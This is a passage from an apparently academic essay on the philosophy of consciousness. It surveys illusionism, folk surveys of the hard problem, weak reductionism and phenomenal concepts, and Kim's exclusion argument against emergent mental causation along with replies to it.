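People argue similarly about flying saucers. If balloons and aircraft lights account for every sighting, the sightings give us no reason to believe in visitors from space.

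Chalmers replies that a belief about one's own pain contains the pain, so an explanation that leaves out experience explains only what people are inclined to say. He also thinks that we know our experiences by being directly acquainted with them, and that this justifies our beliefs about them, whatever caused those beliefs. Frankish objects that to think or talk about an experience, a person must represent it, and representations can be wrong. So even if acquaintance is infallible, our beliefs about experience could still be wrong.

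Chalmers's other reply is better. A physicist could explain why I believe there is a table in front of me by describing atoms, light and my brain, without mentioning a table. My belief would still be justified, because those atoms make up the table. Similarly, an explanation that never mentions experience might still describe processes that experience causes or helps to make up. Step 2 is plausible only if experience has no such role, and solving the meta-problem would not show that it has none.

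Physicalists can use this reply, and so can anyone who thinks that experience affects the brain, but not those who think that experience does nothing, as Jackson did in 1982. Chalmers admits that some discomfort remains even for those who can use it. If brain processes could have produced our beliefs without any experience, as those who think zombies are possible say, the truth of those beliefs looks like luck. He concludes that neither illusionists nor their opponents have a satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity.

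Chalmers still hopes that solving the meta-problem, which is to explain why people find consciousness puzzling, will help with the hard problem. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts it, because each side can give its own account of the puzzlement and we have no way to tell which is right.

### Whether "consciousness" names one thing

In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?*, the philosopher Tim Bayne (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether the word "consciousness" belongs in science at all. A good scientific concept groups things that share an underlying nature, and he thinks "consciousness" may group things that don't belong together or leave out things that do. He cites the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who argued in 1988 that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness".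 Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of Chile, has the word *rakizuam*, which covers some of the same ground but also includes an awareness of depending on other people and on nature.

As Bayne says, these languages had no word for quarks either, so their lack of a synonym for "consciousness" settles nothing. His worry about grouping is more serious for scientists who want a single theory that covers babies, bees and machines, but it does little to remove the hard problem. Researchers who gave up the word "consciousness" could still ask why a burn hurts, and people asked about pain long before philosophers had a general term for experience.

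### The comparison with life

Many strong reductionists rely on the history of science. The Open University's *Introducing consciousness* gives a favourable version of their case. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, biologists commonly held that life depends on a special vital force. This was reasonable, because lifeless things decay while living things repair and reproduce themselves, and nobody knew of a physical process that could do that. Biologists then found the chemical processes responsible and no longer needed the force. Scientists have had similar success almost everywhere else, so on this view we should expect it for consciousness too.

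This history fits Chalmers's reply that only functions puzzled the vitalists. Dennett answered in 1996 by imagining a vitalist who accepts explanations of growth, reproduction and self-repair but insists that these explanations leave out life itself. We would think this person was confused, and Dennett suggested that future generations will think the same of people who insist on the hard problem.

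Dennett's example of the vitalist shows that someone can feel strongly that an explanation has left something out when it hasn't. But we think the vitalist is confused because we cannot say what "life itself" would be, apart from what living things do. With pain, we can say that a complete account of the behaviour might leave out how the pain feels. Illusionists deny that there is any such feel, so the comparison persuades only people who already have some doubt that it exists.

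Almost all the successes on record are cases where scientists explained what something does. Where a feeling was involved, as with the warmth of a fire, they explained the fire but not the feeling. This long run of successes is good evidence that scientists will explain everything the brain does, but weaker evidence that they will explain feelings, unless feelings are also a matter of what the brain does.

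The Open University's course mentions two other possible exceptions, moral and aesthetic properties. We probably cannot deduce from the physical facts that an action is disloyal or that a vase is elegant. Some people conclude that such properties are really our own responses, which we project on to things. Illusionists treat feels in much the same way, but they face an extra difficulty, because a felt response is what they are trying to explain away.

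### How many people see a problem

Most of these arguments start from the claim that experience seems impossible to explain physically. Chalmers thinks that most reflective people have this intuition, at least in Western cultures. If only philosophers have it, that is some reason to suspect that their training produces it.

Díaz tested this in four small online studies, reported in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021). In the first, 58 people read that scientists had found activity in one region of the brain whenever anyone feels pain, and that the location of the activity within that region determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read that every sample of water consists of H₂O. Eighty-one per cent agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain is just that activity. Their ratings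 for pain did not differ significantly from their ratings for water.

In the second study, Díaz gave some of the 64 participants less information or none, and the results for pain were almost the same, although people agreed more readily about water. In the third, he told 60 people that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that people have debated the connection for centuries. Agreement fell to 47 per cent for the claim about explanation and 57 per cent for the claim that pain is just brain activity. About half of the reasons people gave for rejecting the second claim were complaints that the science was incomplete.

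The last study, with 119 people, combined four questions into one score. By this measure, 41 per cent leaned towards thinking that pain poses a special problem, 48 per cent leaned against and 11 per cent were in the middle. People who thought the science was good were less likely to see a problem. A tendency to reflect, or to attend to one's own feelings, made no significant difference. Díaz concluded that the intuition is not widespread, that it comes from doubts about the science, and that there is probably no hard problem.

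The numbers suggest that most people don't come to the question firmly opposed to reduction, and that a few sentences can change their answers. The rest of the conclusion is doubtful. Someone can believe that pain is just brain activity and still find the connection inexplicable, as Levine thought possible. People may also rate the science poorly because they already think it cannot explain pain. Díaz tried to rule this out, but he measured inner attention with questions about things like the importance of being in touch with one's emotions, which have little to do with noticing how a pain feels.

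Other surveys had more mixed results. Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025), in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness*, asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion. People generally treated digestion as physical but were divided about consciousness, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to call it non-physical. In an earlier study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, philosophers mostly denied that a robot could see red or feel pain, while other people denied only that it could feel pain. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended that work across cultures and argued that most people don't have the philosophers' concept of experience. But "seeing red" can simply mean detecting red, which a robot can do. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, also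 doubts that such experiments are valid.

Philosophers are more inclined to see a problem. In late 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the PhilPapers survey, which was open to those around the world who publish in English. They were 23 per cent of those invited. About a thousand answered the question of whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards "yes", against 30 per cent for "no". Asked about theories of consciousness, 33 per cent chose functionalism, 22 per cent dualism, 13 per cent the identity of experience with brain processes and 8 per cent panpsychism. Fewer than 5 per cent chose eliminativism, the option closest to illusionism.

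Only 32 per cent of respondents opposed physicalism and 52 per cent favoured it, so many of those who see a hard problem must have some reason other than rejecting physicalism. The most popular view of zombies, held by 37 per cent, was that they are conceivable but impossible. Another 24 per cent said that they could have existed, and 16 per cent said that we cannot conceive of them.

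## The reply that experience simply is a brain process, 1990 to the present

The most popular view of zombies in the PhilPapers survey was that we can conceive of them but they could not have existed. Weak reductionists agree. They hold that an experience is a brain process, so neither could occur without the other, and they accept that nobody could work this out from a description of the brain alone. They accept Levine's explanatory gap but deny that it shows anything non-physical exists. Place and Smart identified sensations with brain processes in the 1950s, but their successors also have to answer Kripke, Jackson and Chalmers.

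### Why an identity might need no explanation

The philosopher David Papineau (2010) argues in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* that if pain is the firing of C-fibres, we don't need to explain why they go together. Similarly, it makes no sense to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, because they were one man. Papineau traces this to the fact that identities are necessary. An explanation usually tells us why things turned out one way when they might have turned out another, and Twain could not have turned out to be someone else.

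Papineau thinks we keep asking for an explanation because we don't really believe that experience is a brain process, even when we call ourselves physicalists. People say that the brain "generates" experience or "gives rise to" it, which is how we talk about two different things, such as fire and smoke. Nobody says that H₂O gives rise to water, because water is H₂O. Papineau also points out that we can't make sense of Cicero existing without Tully, since both names refer to the same Roman. Yet zombies, which are physically identical to us but have no experience, seem possible at first to most physicalists. He infers that these physicalists still half believe that experience is something extra. Anyone who fully accepted the identity, he says, would find nothing left to explain.

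This may well describe how many physicalists think, but it doesn't show that the question about pain is confused. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that even the identity of Twain and Clemens follows from other facts. Suppose someone accepts that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, that he signed it "Mark Twain" and that our use of the name goes back to him, but insists that Mark Twain never existed. We would reply that he has already granted that Twain existed. By contrast, someone can accept every physical fact about C-fibres and still wonder whether their firing hurts.

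Scientific identities also differ from the identity of Twain and Clemens. McGinn, in *Against Identity Theories*, observes that we don't normally reverse "water is H₂O" and say "H₂O is water", although we can say that Clemens was Twain. People who say that water is H₂O usually mean that it consists of H₂O. If "pain is the firing of C-fibres" is also meant as a claim about what pain consists of, it is reasonable to ask how something that hurts could consist of that.

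### The evidence for the identity

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a weak reductionist would identify an experience with a brain process. Researchers look for stimuli that reliably lead people to report a certain experience, then for the brain process that reliably accompanies those reports. But this correlation doesn't establish the identity, because a strong emergentist who believes in a law connecting the two would expect it too.

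Weak reductionists therefore add Smart's argument from simplicity, that if experiences are brain processes, no basic law is needed to connect them. Block and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker made a related point in 1999. We would have to ask what mechanism links heat to the motion of molecules if heat only accompanied that motion, but not if heat is that motion.

The other argument starts from causal closure. If the pain of touching a hot stove is one of the physical events that move the hand, it can have that effect without violating causal closure. Papineau notes that this argument doesn't require us to know which brain process pain is. It supports the claim that every kind of experience is some physical kind, even where nobody has yet found a correlated brain process.

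The argument from simplicity is the weaker of the two. We should prefer the theory with fewer things in it only if it accounts for everything we know, and opponents say that includes how pain feels. The argument about causes is better, but its conclusion is only that pain must be physical if it has effects, which doesn't explain how pain could be physical.

### Deducing that water boils

In familiar cases such as heat, we seem to have more than a simple theory that gets the causes right, since we can see how moving molecules do everything that heat does. Block and Stalnaker doubted that this amounts to a deduction, even for water. As Polger says, "humble water turns out to be rather important". If nobody can deduce the facts about water from physics, yet water is physical, then our failure to deduce the facts about pain is not evidence that pain is non-physical.

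Chalmers and Jackson think that we could deduce that water boils if we had a long enough list of facts. The list contains every fact about particles and the laws they obey, every fact about what anybody experiences, a "you are here" marker, and a statement that there is nothing else. The deduction then runs like this:

1. The positions, masses and movements of the particles settle where larger bodies are, what they consist of and how they behave. So we can work out that collections of H₂O molecules fill the lakes, fall from clouds and boil at 100°C at sea level.
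2. By combining the physical facts with the facts about experience, we can work out how this stuff looks and tastes to people.
3. The marker tells us that these are the lakes and clouds around us.
4. Anyone who understands the word "water" and knows all this can tell, without further evidence, that the stuff is water.
5. So water boils at 100°C at sea level.

On Block and Stalnaker's view, the reasoning is more like this:

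1. Physics tells us that H₂O boils at 100°C at sea level.
2. Physics does not mention water, and understanding the word "water" does not tell us what water consists of.
3. We observe that H₂O is present wherever there is water, and that the two behave alike.
4. The best explanation is that water is H₂O and not something else that always accompanies it.
5. So water boils at 100°C at sea level.

Chalmers and Jackson think step 4 needs only an understanding of the word "water", but Block and Stalnaker think it is a judgement about which hypothesis is better, of the kind scientists make all the time, and that it might turn out wrong.

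Block and Stalnaker imagined a woman who has never heard that water consists of molecules. She is given all of physics and a description of a boiling kettle in terms of particles. She still can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows, the rivers on her planet contain another substance, XYZ. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only the information that the description is of her own surroundings.

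A second example was "ghost heat", a non-physical stuff that does everything molecular motion does to warm things. Physics doesn't rule out ghost heat, and we reject it because the world is simpler without it. Chalmers and Jackson agree, but say that we use simplicity to find out which facts belong on the list, and that the list's last item then rules out ghost heat.

Block and Stalnaker also argued that nobody can define "water" exactly. Chalmers and Jackson accept this but say that the deduction doesn't need a definition. They compare it with the kind of example about knowledge that the philosopher Edmund Gettier made famous. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, so he concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most people can tell that Smith's conclusion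 is true and that he doesn't know it, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge without success.

Block and Stalnaker give the better account of how chemists found out about water. Chalmers and Jackson ask whether anything about water would be left to find out if we knew everything else, and it is hard to think of anything. But they include in "everything else" all the facts about experience, because we recognise water partly by how it looks and feels. They do not claim that the facts about particles alone would be enough.

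The dispute about consciousness depends less than one might expect on who is right about water. Balog, a physicalist, holds in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) that water and pain differ whichever side is right about words. In her view, what we know about H₂O rules out the suggestion that water is something else that merely accompanies it, but what we know about the brain leaves the same suggestion about pain perfectly intelligible. Levine's argument doesn't depend on deduction either. According to Seeger, who traced the example of boiling water through Levine's writings, the later version does without analysing concepts and accepts that scientists justify reductions by what they explain. So weak reductionists still have to say what is special about pain.

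### Two ways of thinking about one thing

Many who hold that experience is a brain process say that our way of thinking about pain is special, not pain itself. They call the concepts we use "phenomenal concepts". Daniel Stoljar (2005), in *Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, named this reply the phenomenal concept strategy and criticised several versions of it. According to Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, our having these concepts can explain the facts that opponents of physicalism say only a non-reductive account of experience can explain.

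Brian Loar gave the first influential version of this reply in 1990. *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* (Polcyn, 2007) discusses one of his examples, in which you can know that a bottle contains CH₃CH₂OH without knowing that it contains alcohol, although they are the same thing. Having two unconnected concepts doesn't prove that there are two things.

Alcohol is too easy a case, however. We think of it as the stuff that makes people drunk, and making people drunk is a further fact about it. If we likewise thought of pain as whatever has a certain feel, the feel would be a further fact about C-fibres, and physicalists would have to explain it. Loar answered that we recognise pain directly. Someone who knows no botany may be able to spot a certain kind of cactus and think "one of those". She recognises it by how it looks to her, which is an effect it has on her. But she recognises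 a pain by its feel, which is the pain itself rather than an effect of it.

Papineau and Balog explain how this could work by supposing that the concept contains the experience. In 2002 Papineau compared the concept to a phrase with a gap, "the experience: —", which we fill with an experience we are having or imagining, much as we put a word between quotation marks to talk about it. On Balog's version, when I think about my present headache in this way, the thought is about the headache because the headache is part of the thought, whereas a thought about water contains no water.

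If this is right, we should expect an explanatory gap even if experiences are brain processes. We can think about a headache in this way without knowing anything about what headaches do, so learning what brain processes do will never lead us to this way of thinking. Mary, in her black-and-white room, could not think about seeing red in this way because she had no experience of red to use in the thought.

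Papineau also uses the idea to explain why the identity seems false. Suppose I think that seeing red is a certain activity in V4, a brain area that deals with colour. Thinking about seeing red is likely to call up an image of red, and thinking about V4 is not, so the description of V4 seems to leave the experience out. Papineau called this mistake the "antipathetic fallacy", since we can refer to something without having it in our minds at the time.

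The philosopher Pär Sundström objected that we would then make the same mistake elsewhere. The words "John's most salient current experience" don't call up an image of red either, but if someone tells us that this experience is John's seeing red, we don't suspect that there are two experiences. Papineau replied that perhaps we do imagine red while thinking about John, and he accepted that this needed testing.

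Even a perfect account of phenomenal concepts would not show that experiences are physical. Polcyn complained that Loar never explained why two different concepts should pick out the same thing. Chalmers, who thinks experience is not physical, also believes that our concepts of experiences contain the experiences. Appealing to phenomenal concepts can show at most that physicalism would be hard to understand even if it were true.

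### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argued that the strategy cannot do even this. His argument applies to any feature of our concepts that physicalists might use to explain the gap:

1. Either we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves whose concepts lack the feature, or we cannot.
2. If we can, then the physical facts do not explain why our concepts have it. This is a new gap, just like the old one.
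3. If we cannot, then when we conceive of zombies, we conceive of creatures whose concepts have the feature too.
4. But zombies do not know what we know about experience.
5. So in that case the feature does not explain how we know it.
6. So either physics does not explain the feature, or the feature does not explain our knowledge.

Physicalists most need to resist step 4. Chalmers supports it by imagining Mary's zombie twin leaving her own black-and-white room. Zombie Mary can now sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she can't learn what it is like. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond what they do. The one who says "no" seems to be right, although a human who said the same would be wrong.

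One reply is that Mary, like her twin, may learn only "I am in this state now", just as somebody who knows the whole history of the world might still need a clock to tell the time. Chalmers answers that this kind of ignorance depends on the person's own position, so nobody else who knows all the physical facts could be ignorant in that way about Mary's state. But a second scientist who had never seen colours could know all the physical facts, including what is happening in Mary's brain, and still not know what seeing the tomato is like for her. This is a good answer, and it suggests that Mary learns more than which state she is in.

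A bolder reply is that zombies know as much about their own states as we know about ours. On this view, they have no experiences, but they do have what Chalmers calls "schmenomenal" states, and their beliefs about those states are true and well founded. Chalmers answers that people who conceive of zombies are not imagining creatures with a rich inner life of another kind. His argument needs only a conceivable duplicate with no such inner life, and someone who already accepts that zombies are conceivable will find this hard to deny.

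Balog accepts the conclusion in step 6 but denies that it counts against physicalism. The feature she proposes is that our concepts of experiences contain those experiences. If we describe this feature in physical terms, physics explains it, but it doesn't explain how we know what pain is like. If we describe it as a thought that contains a felt pain, it explains that knowledge, but physics doesn't explain it. Balog holds that these are two descriptions of one fact, so the new gap is no more evidence of something non-physical than the old one was. Chalmers would say that a physicalist is not entitled to assume that there is only one fact. Balog replies that Chalmers is not entitled to assume that a gap in explanation is a gap in the world. She calls this a stalemate, in which each side can defend itself only by relying on what the other rejects.

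Balog and Chalmers disagree less than they seem to. Chalmers said in the same paper that he was not trying to refute physicalism. He thought that accepting a gap between physical processes and phenomenal concepts was the most reasonable response for a weak reductionist. He objected that the strategy then gives no one a new reason to think the gap is harmless. Balog's reply shows that weak reductionism is consistent, but a reader who doubted the identity before hearing about phenomenal concepts can still doubt it.

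### Whether the identity is better than an emergent law

A strong emergentist and a weak reductionist both explain Ann's pain by starting from the fact that her C-fibres are firing. The emergentist adds a basic law that pain occurs whenever C-fibres fire, while the reductionist adds that the firing of C-fibres is pain. Each can then deduce that Ann is in pain. Both learned what they add by observing that pain and C-fibre firing occur together, and neither can derive it from anything more basic. Chalmers and Jackson conclude that the identity plays the same role in the explanation as the law and is just as unexplained.

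This seems correct as a point about explanation. Weak reductionists say that identities don't need explaining, but the other identities they cite can be deduced from facts that don't include them, as Mark Twain's identity with Samuel Clemens can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that physicists accept such links without explanation only at the foundations of physics, as when they treated electricity and magnetism as one force. Brains are not part of those foundations. Weak reductionists can answer that only concepts of experience contain the things they are about, so we should expect this identity to be unlike the others. That would explain why we cannot deduce it, but strong emergentists can explain this just as easily by saying that experience and the brain process are two things.

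Even if pain is a brain process, we would still not know whether octopuses, or Levine's hydraulic aliens, feel it. Papineau leaves open whether pain is a particular kind of nerve activity or a more general property that other creatures could share. An emergentist has the same trouble deciding which creatures a basic law covers.

The two views still differ about what exists. Strong emergentism seems to allow a world with all our physics and no pain, but weak reductionism does not. An emergentist might say that the law linking brain states to experience could not have been otherwise, and then both views would rule out such a world. Balog notes that a view with basic mental properties, tied to physical ones by a brute necessity, would still not be physicalism. It would differ from her view only in counting two properties where she counts one.

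That difference affects what pain can do. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, it does whatever the firing does, including moving the hand. If it is a second property, it either has physical effects of its own or has none. If it has them, neuroscientists might one day find nerve cells behaving in ways that their physical causes don't explain. If it has none, no experiment could decide between the two views, and Balog thinks we would have to compare them as whole systems, by how simple they are and how much they explain.

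Not all philosophers who make that comparison agree with her. Levine, who has moved towards strong emergentism, now leans towards treating a subject's relation to its own experience as basic, according to Closer To Truth. Weak reductionists can't offer him a better explanation of experience. Their best argument is that pain plainly makes people do things, and that if pain is identical to a brain process, it can do so without any change to physics.

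## Whether emergent consciousness could cause anything, 1989 to the present

If pain is a brain process, it can move a hand the way other brain processes do. Strong emergentists can't say this, because they think pain is something additional to the brain process. From 1989 on, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that an additional pain would have nothing left to cause. Many scientists who call consciousness emergent mean a weaker kind of emergence, which his argument does not count against.

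### Gliders

Bedau defined this milder kind in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A state of a whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules its parts obey and from outside conditions, such as how the parts started out, but only a simulation can show this. A simulation applies the rules repeatedly, one step at a time.

His simplest example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step:

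- a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive;
- a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that cycles through four shapes and shifts one cell diagonally with each cycle. The cells never move and the rules include nothing about motion, but on a screen the glider moves across the grid.

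A glider alone on the grid is not weakly emergent, because four steps are enough to show where it will be after four million. Whether a random pattern will produce a glider is harder to predict. Bedau ran two random patterns, and one was forming a glider after 26 steps while the other had produced none after 115. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino throws off gliders and debris until it settles down after 1,103 steps, and the only known way to find this out is to run it. A being with unlimited powers of calculation would still have to go through the steps, only faster. Conway proved that Life patterns can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method could tell, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

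A result may not be emergent just because predicting it takes a simulation. Nora Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds that it must be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of all its details, such as "a glider heading south-east." Predicting a patternless scatter of cells might also take a simulation, but the scatter has no short description, and it would be odd to call it emergent.

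Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life destroy any glider that runs into them. The rules for the cells account for everything that happens in the collision, but the glider still has effects because it consists of those cells. If pain were weakly emergent, it would be related to nerve cells in a similar way. But many people think they can imagine the same brain without the pain, whereas nobody can coherently imagine the same live cells without the glider.

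### Chalmers's one clear case

In *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), a chapter based on his 2002 workshop text, Chalmers repeated his claim that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He thought a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including the facts of chemistry, biology and economics.

Someone might object that nobody has derived all the laws of chemistry from those of physics. Chalmers answered that the being would not need to. If it knew where every atom was at every moment, it could tell where the molecules were, whatever laws they followed. This is a good answer, but it assumes the being has a great deal of information. Even if atoms moved in unheard-of ways inside living bodies, the being could still tell from their positions where the bodies were.

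Chalmers therefore asked whether the laws of physics and the initial conditions would be enough to predict how particles move. He used the term emergent behaviour for cases where they would not, because particles follow additional laws when they form certain large arrangements. This is a form of downward causation, since the state of the whole affects the parts. Emergent qualities, such as the smell of ammonia, are different, and emergent qualities and emergent behaviour could each exist without the other. Experience might exist but have no effects, or living matter might move in ways that physics alone could not predict while nobody felt anything. Chalmers was confident that consciousness is an emergent quality, but did not know whether there is any emergent behaviour.

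### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim thought that emergentists could not be content with a consciousness that causes nothing, because they believe it built cities and sent spacecraft to Jupiter. In *Emergence: Core Ideas and Issues* (2006), he argued that emergent consciousness cannot have the effects they attribute to it.

Kim began with the effects of one experience on another. Suppose Ann touches a hot stove and the pain frightens her. According to emergentists, her fear emerges from a state of her brain, and whenever that state is present she will be afraid, whatever came before it. So the pain can frighten her only by helping to produce that brain state. Kim pointed out that we relieve pain in the same way when we take ibuprofen, which works by acting on the body. If he is right, pain cannot have mental effects unless it also has physical ones.

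He then argued that it has no physical ones:

1. When Ann touches the stove, her nervous system goes into a certain state, N, and pain emerges from N.
2. Suppose that the pain makes her hand pull away.
3. Whenever N occurs, pain occurs. So if pain is enough to move the hand, N is enough too.
4. N does not move the hand by way of the pain, as one domino knocks over a third by way of a second. The pain does not come after N, and the nerve impulses run all the way to the muscles without it.
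5. So N is a sufficient cause of the movement by itself.
6. If the pain is also a sufficient cause, then every such movement has two, like a murder victim whom two gunmen shoot at the same moment.
7. It is hard to believe that this happens every time anybody acts on a feeling. It would not help emergentists anyway, because they want the pain to contribute something that N does not.
8. So unless the pain is N, it does nothing.

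When someone touches a hot stove, their hand usually starts to move before they feel anything, because the reflex runs through the spinal cord. This does not affect the argument, which applies equally well when Ann holds her hand under the cold tap for ten minutes because it hurts.

In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), Kim objected to one kind of downward causation but accepted another. He considered an analogy by the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who compared consciousness to a wheel that carries its molecules along as it rolls downhill. Kim thought it circular to say that the state of a whole causes the state its parts are in at the same moment, since the whole is in its state only because the parts are in theirs. But he saw nothing odd in a whole affecting its parts a moment later, as when a bird flies across a garden and takes its tail with it. A one-kilogram vase that falls from a window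 also scatters molecules on the pavement, though no molecule in the vase weighs a kilogram.

The vase's mass is the sum of its parts' masses, so it does not compete with them as a cause. Kim's objection applies only to properties that we cannot account for in a similar way. He concluded that these properties either turn out to be reducible or cause nothing.

### Why Kim thought feelings escape reduction

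Kim's model of reduction follows the argument about the gene. We define a property by what it does, find its realizer (Kim's term for whatever does that job), and explain how the realizer does it.

Kim added the principle that if something has a property because it has a certain realizer, the property has exactly the same effects as the realizer on that occasion. If we could define pain by what it does, Ann's pain would be N, and it would move her hand because N does.

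Kim thought the model would work for many mental abilities, such as perceiving, reasoning and using information to guide behaviour. Engineers already know how to begin building machines with these abilities. He did not think anyone knew how to begin designing a machine that feels pain. We might produce one by copying a brain we already know to be conscious, but we would not understand why it worked. He thought the difficulty arises because the feel of pain is an intrinsic quality, rather than a function that pain performs.

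Kim's own argument implies that the feel of pain has no effects. He accepted this, and the title of his 2005 book, *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, reflects it. He held that everything in the mind is physical except the way experiences feel, which has no effects. Like Jackson's position in 1982, this is uncomfortable because it implies that when Ann says the burn hurts, the hurting plays no part in making her say it.

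Weak reductionists can accept the exclusion argument and still avoid this result. Kim held that a property is reducible only if we can define it by what it does, but the exclusion argument requires only that pain is N, not that anyone can derive that fact. Kim's test may also be too strict outside the mind. *Functional reduction and emergence in the physical sciences* (2006) describes cases from physics where his model fails for properties at different spatial scales. If some ordinary physical properties fail the test, a feeling that fails it might still be physical.

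### Whether two causes must compete

Philosophers have attacked Kim's assumption that N and the pain cannot both cause the same effect. Some object to the comparison with two gunmen who shoot the same victim at the same moment. That is a coincidence, and it would be incredible if every murder happened like that. According to emergentists, however, a law guarantees that N and the pain occur together, so their pairing is not a coincidence. This does not answer Kim's other objection, that the pain adds nothing if N is enough without it.

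Other critics say that being enough for an effect is different from causing it. The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued for this in 1992 with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and is shown a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color is enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so it is more accurate to say that it pecked because the triangle was red.

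Peter Menzies, partly in work with Christian List, developed this into an account of causes as difference-makers, on which an effect happens when its cause is present and would not have happened without it. The exact brain state N fails this test, because Ann would still have felt pain and moved her hand if her brain state had been slightly different. Her pain passes, because she would not have moved her hand without it. According to *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, Menzies believed that mental events can cause behaviour even though the physical events that realize them are enough to produce it.

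This is a good defence of the view that pain is a pattern with many possible physical realizers, but a weaker defence of strong emergence. Redness is nothing additional to scarlet, and nothing could be scarlet without being red, whereas a strongly emergent pain is additional to N and could be missing if the laws were different. If the hand would still move when N occurred without the pain, then the pain is like a barometer needle that drops before a storm. If the needle had not dropped, there would probably have been no storm, because the air pressure would have been higher, but the needle does not cause the storm. *Emerging from the Causal Drain* (Corry 2013) describes the most prominent objection to Kim as the claim that his argument leaves some notions of causation untouched. The barometer suggests that some of these notions are too weak to give emergentists what they want.

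Ned Block attacked the exclusion principle itself in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003). He argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a sufficient cause at one level excludes causes at any higher level. Then the molecules exclude the nerve cells, the atoms exclude the molecules, and so on down.
2. Nobody knows whether there is a bottom level. Particles that physicists now consider elementary may have smaller parts, and those may have parts too.
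3. If there is no bottom, something underneath excludes every cause, and nothing ever causes anything.
4. But we know that some things cause others, whatever physicists discover about particles.
5. So sufficient causes at one level do not exclude causes at another.

Block imagined a tobacco company's lawyer arguing, on grounds no court should accept, that the company need not pay damages because it is an open question in physics whether nature has a bottom level, and therefore whether cancer ever killed anyone.

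Kim could answer that his argument doesn't apply to cancer. A tumour grows because of what its cells do, and what the cells do is what their molecules do. If we can identify what happens at each level with what happens at the one below, the levels don't compete as causes, and the higher level loses no causal power to the lower. Block's argument is most damaging to philosophers who think that most higher-level properties are irreducible. Chalmers thinks that only consciousness is irreducible, so on his view the causal power of pain would be at risk, but not that of smoking.

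Block also objected to treating causes as if they divided up a job, like people moving a piano, so that if one does all the lifting, none is left for the other. If a cause is something that produces its effect according to a law, there may be laws at several levels, and we can't add up their contributions. This is a fair criticism of how Kim put his argument, but an emergentist still needs to say what would have happened differently without the pain.

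### Causal powers

In *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), Jessica Wilson gave another account of how a higher-level property can have effects. On her account, a weakly emergent property has some but not all of the causal powers of the property it depends on. A strongly emergent property has at least one causal power that the property it depends on lacks.

A pigeon trained to peck at red things illustrates weak emergence. A triangle's scarlet color has the power to make this pigeon peck, and also the power to make a second pigeon peck that has learned to respond only to scarlet. The triangle's redness has only the first power. Redness is therefore different from scarlet, but it doesn't add a second cause to the first pigeon's pecking, because the power that causes the pecking belongs to both.

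We could say the same about pain and N. N has the power to make Ann pull her hand away and the power to produce a certain image on a brain scanner. If pain has only the first power, it is weakly emergent and Kim has no objection. It's less clear that this explains how pain feels. If a pain is nothing more than a set of powers, Wilson's account is close to strong reductionism and again faces the usual question of why those powers hurt. If there is more to pain than its powers, the account explains what pain does but not how it feels.

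Wilson (2024) has replied to critics who apply her ideas to subjects as different as biochemistry and quantum field theory, which suggests that her notion of weak emergence is useful well beyond the study of the mind. On her definition of strong emergence, a strongly emergent pain has a power that N lacks, so it can make something happen in the body that N and the rest of the physical world would not have brought about. An emergentist who accepts this has to deny causal closure.

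### Denying causal closure

Denying closure does answer Kim's argument, at step 4. Kim assumed that impulses would run from N to the muscles with or without pain. An emergentist can reply that the hand moves only because N gives rise to pain and the pain acts on the nerves. N is still enough for the movement, in the sense that pain and movement always follow it, but only because of the pain.

The philosopher Timothy O'Connor defended such a view in 1994. He required an emergent property to influence a system's behaviour directly, not merely through what its parts do. Bedau called this possible but "uncomfortably like magic". He also noted that philosophers seeking scientific evidence for it, including O'Connor, kept citing the same few papers by Sperry and by the chemist Michael Polanyi, most of them about 25 years old. In a later paper, Bedau wrote that strong emergence "starts where scientific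 explanation ends", although he thought we should accept it if the evidence were good enough.

Emergentists could reply that closure lacks direct evidence too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes two arguments for it. The first is that physicists have found the causes of a great many events and have never needed a mental one. That record is strong, but nobody has yet traced every physical cause of a human action through a living brain. The second, weaker argument is that a non-physical mind would have to add energy to the brain, violating the conservation of energy. Broad suggested in 1925 that a mind might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the total, and others have proposed a mental energy that the brain and mind exchange.

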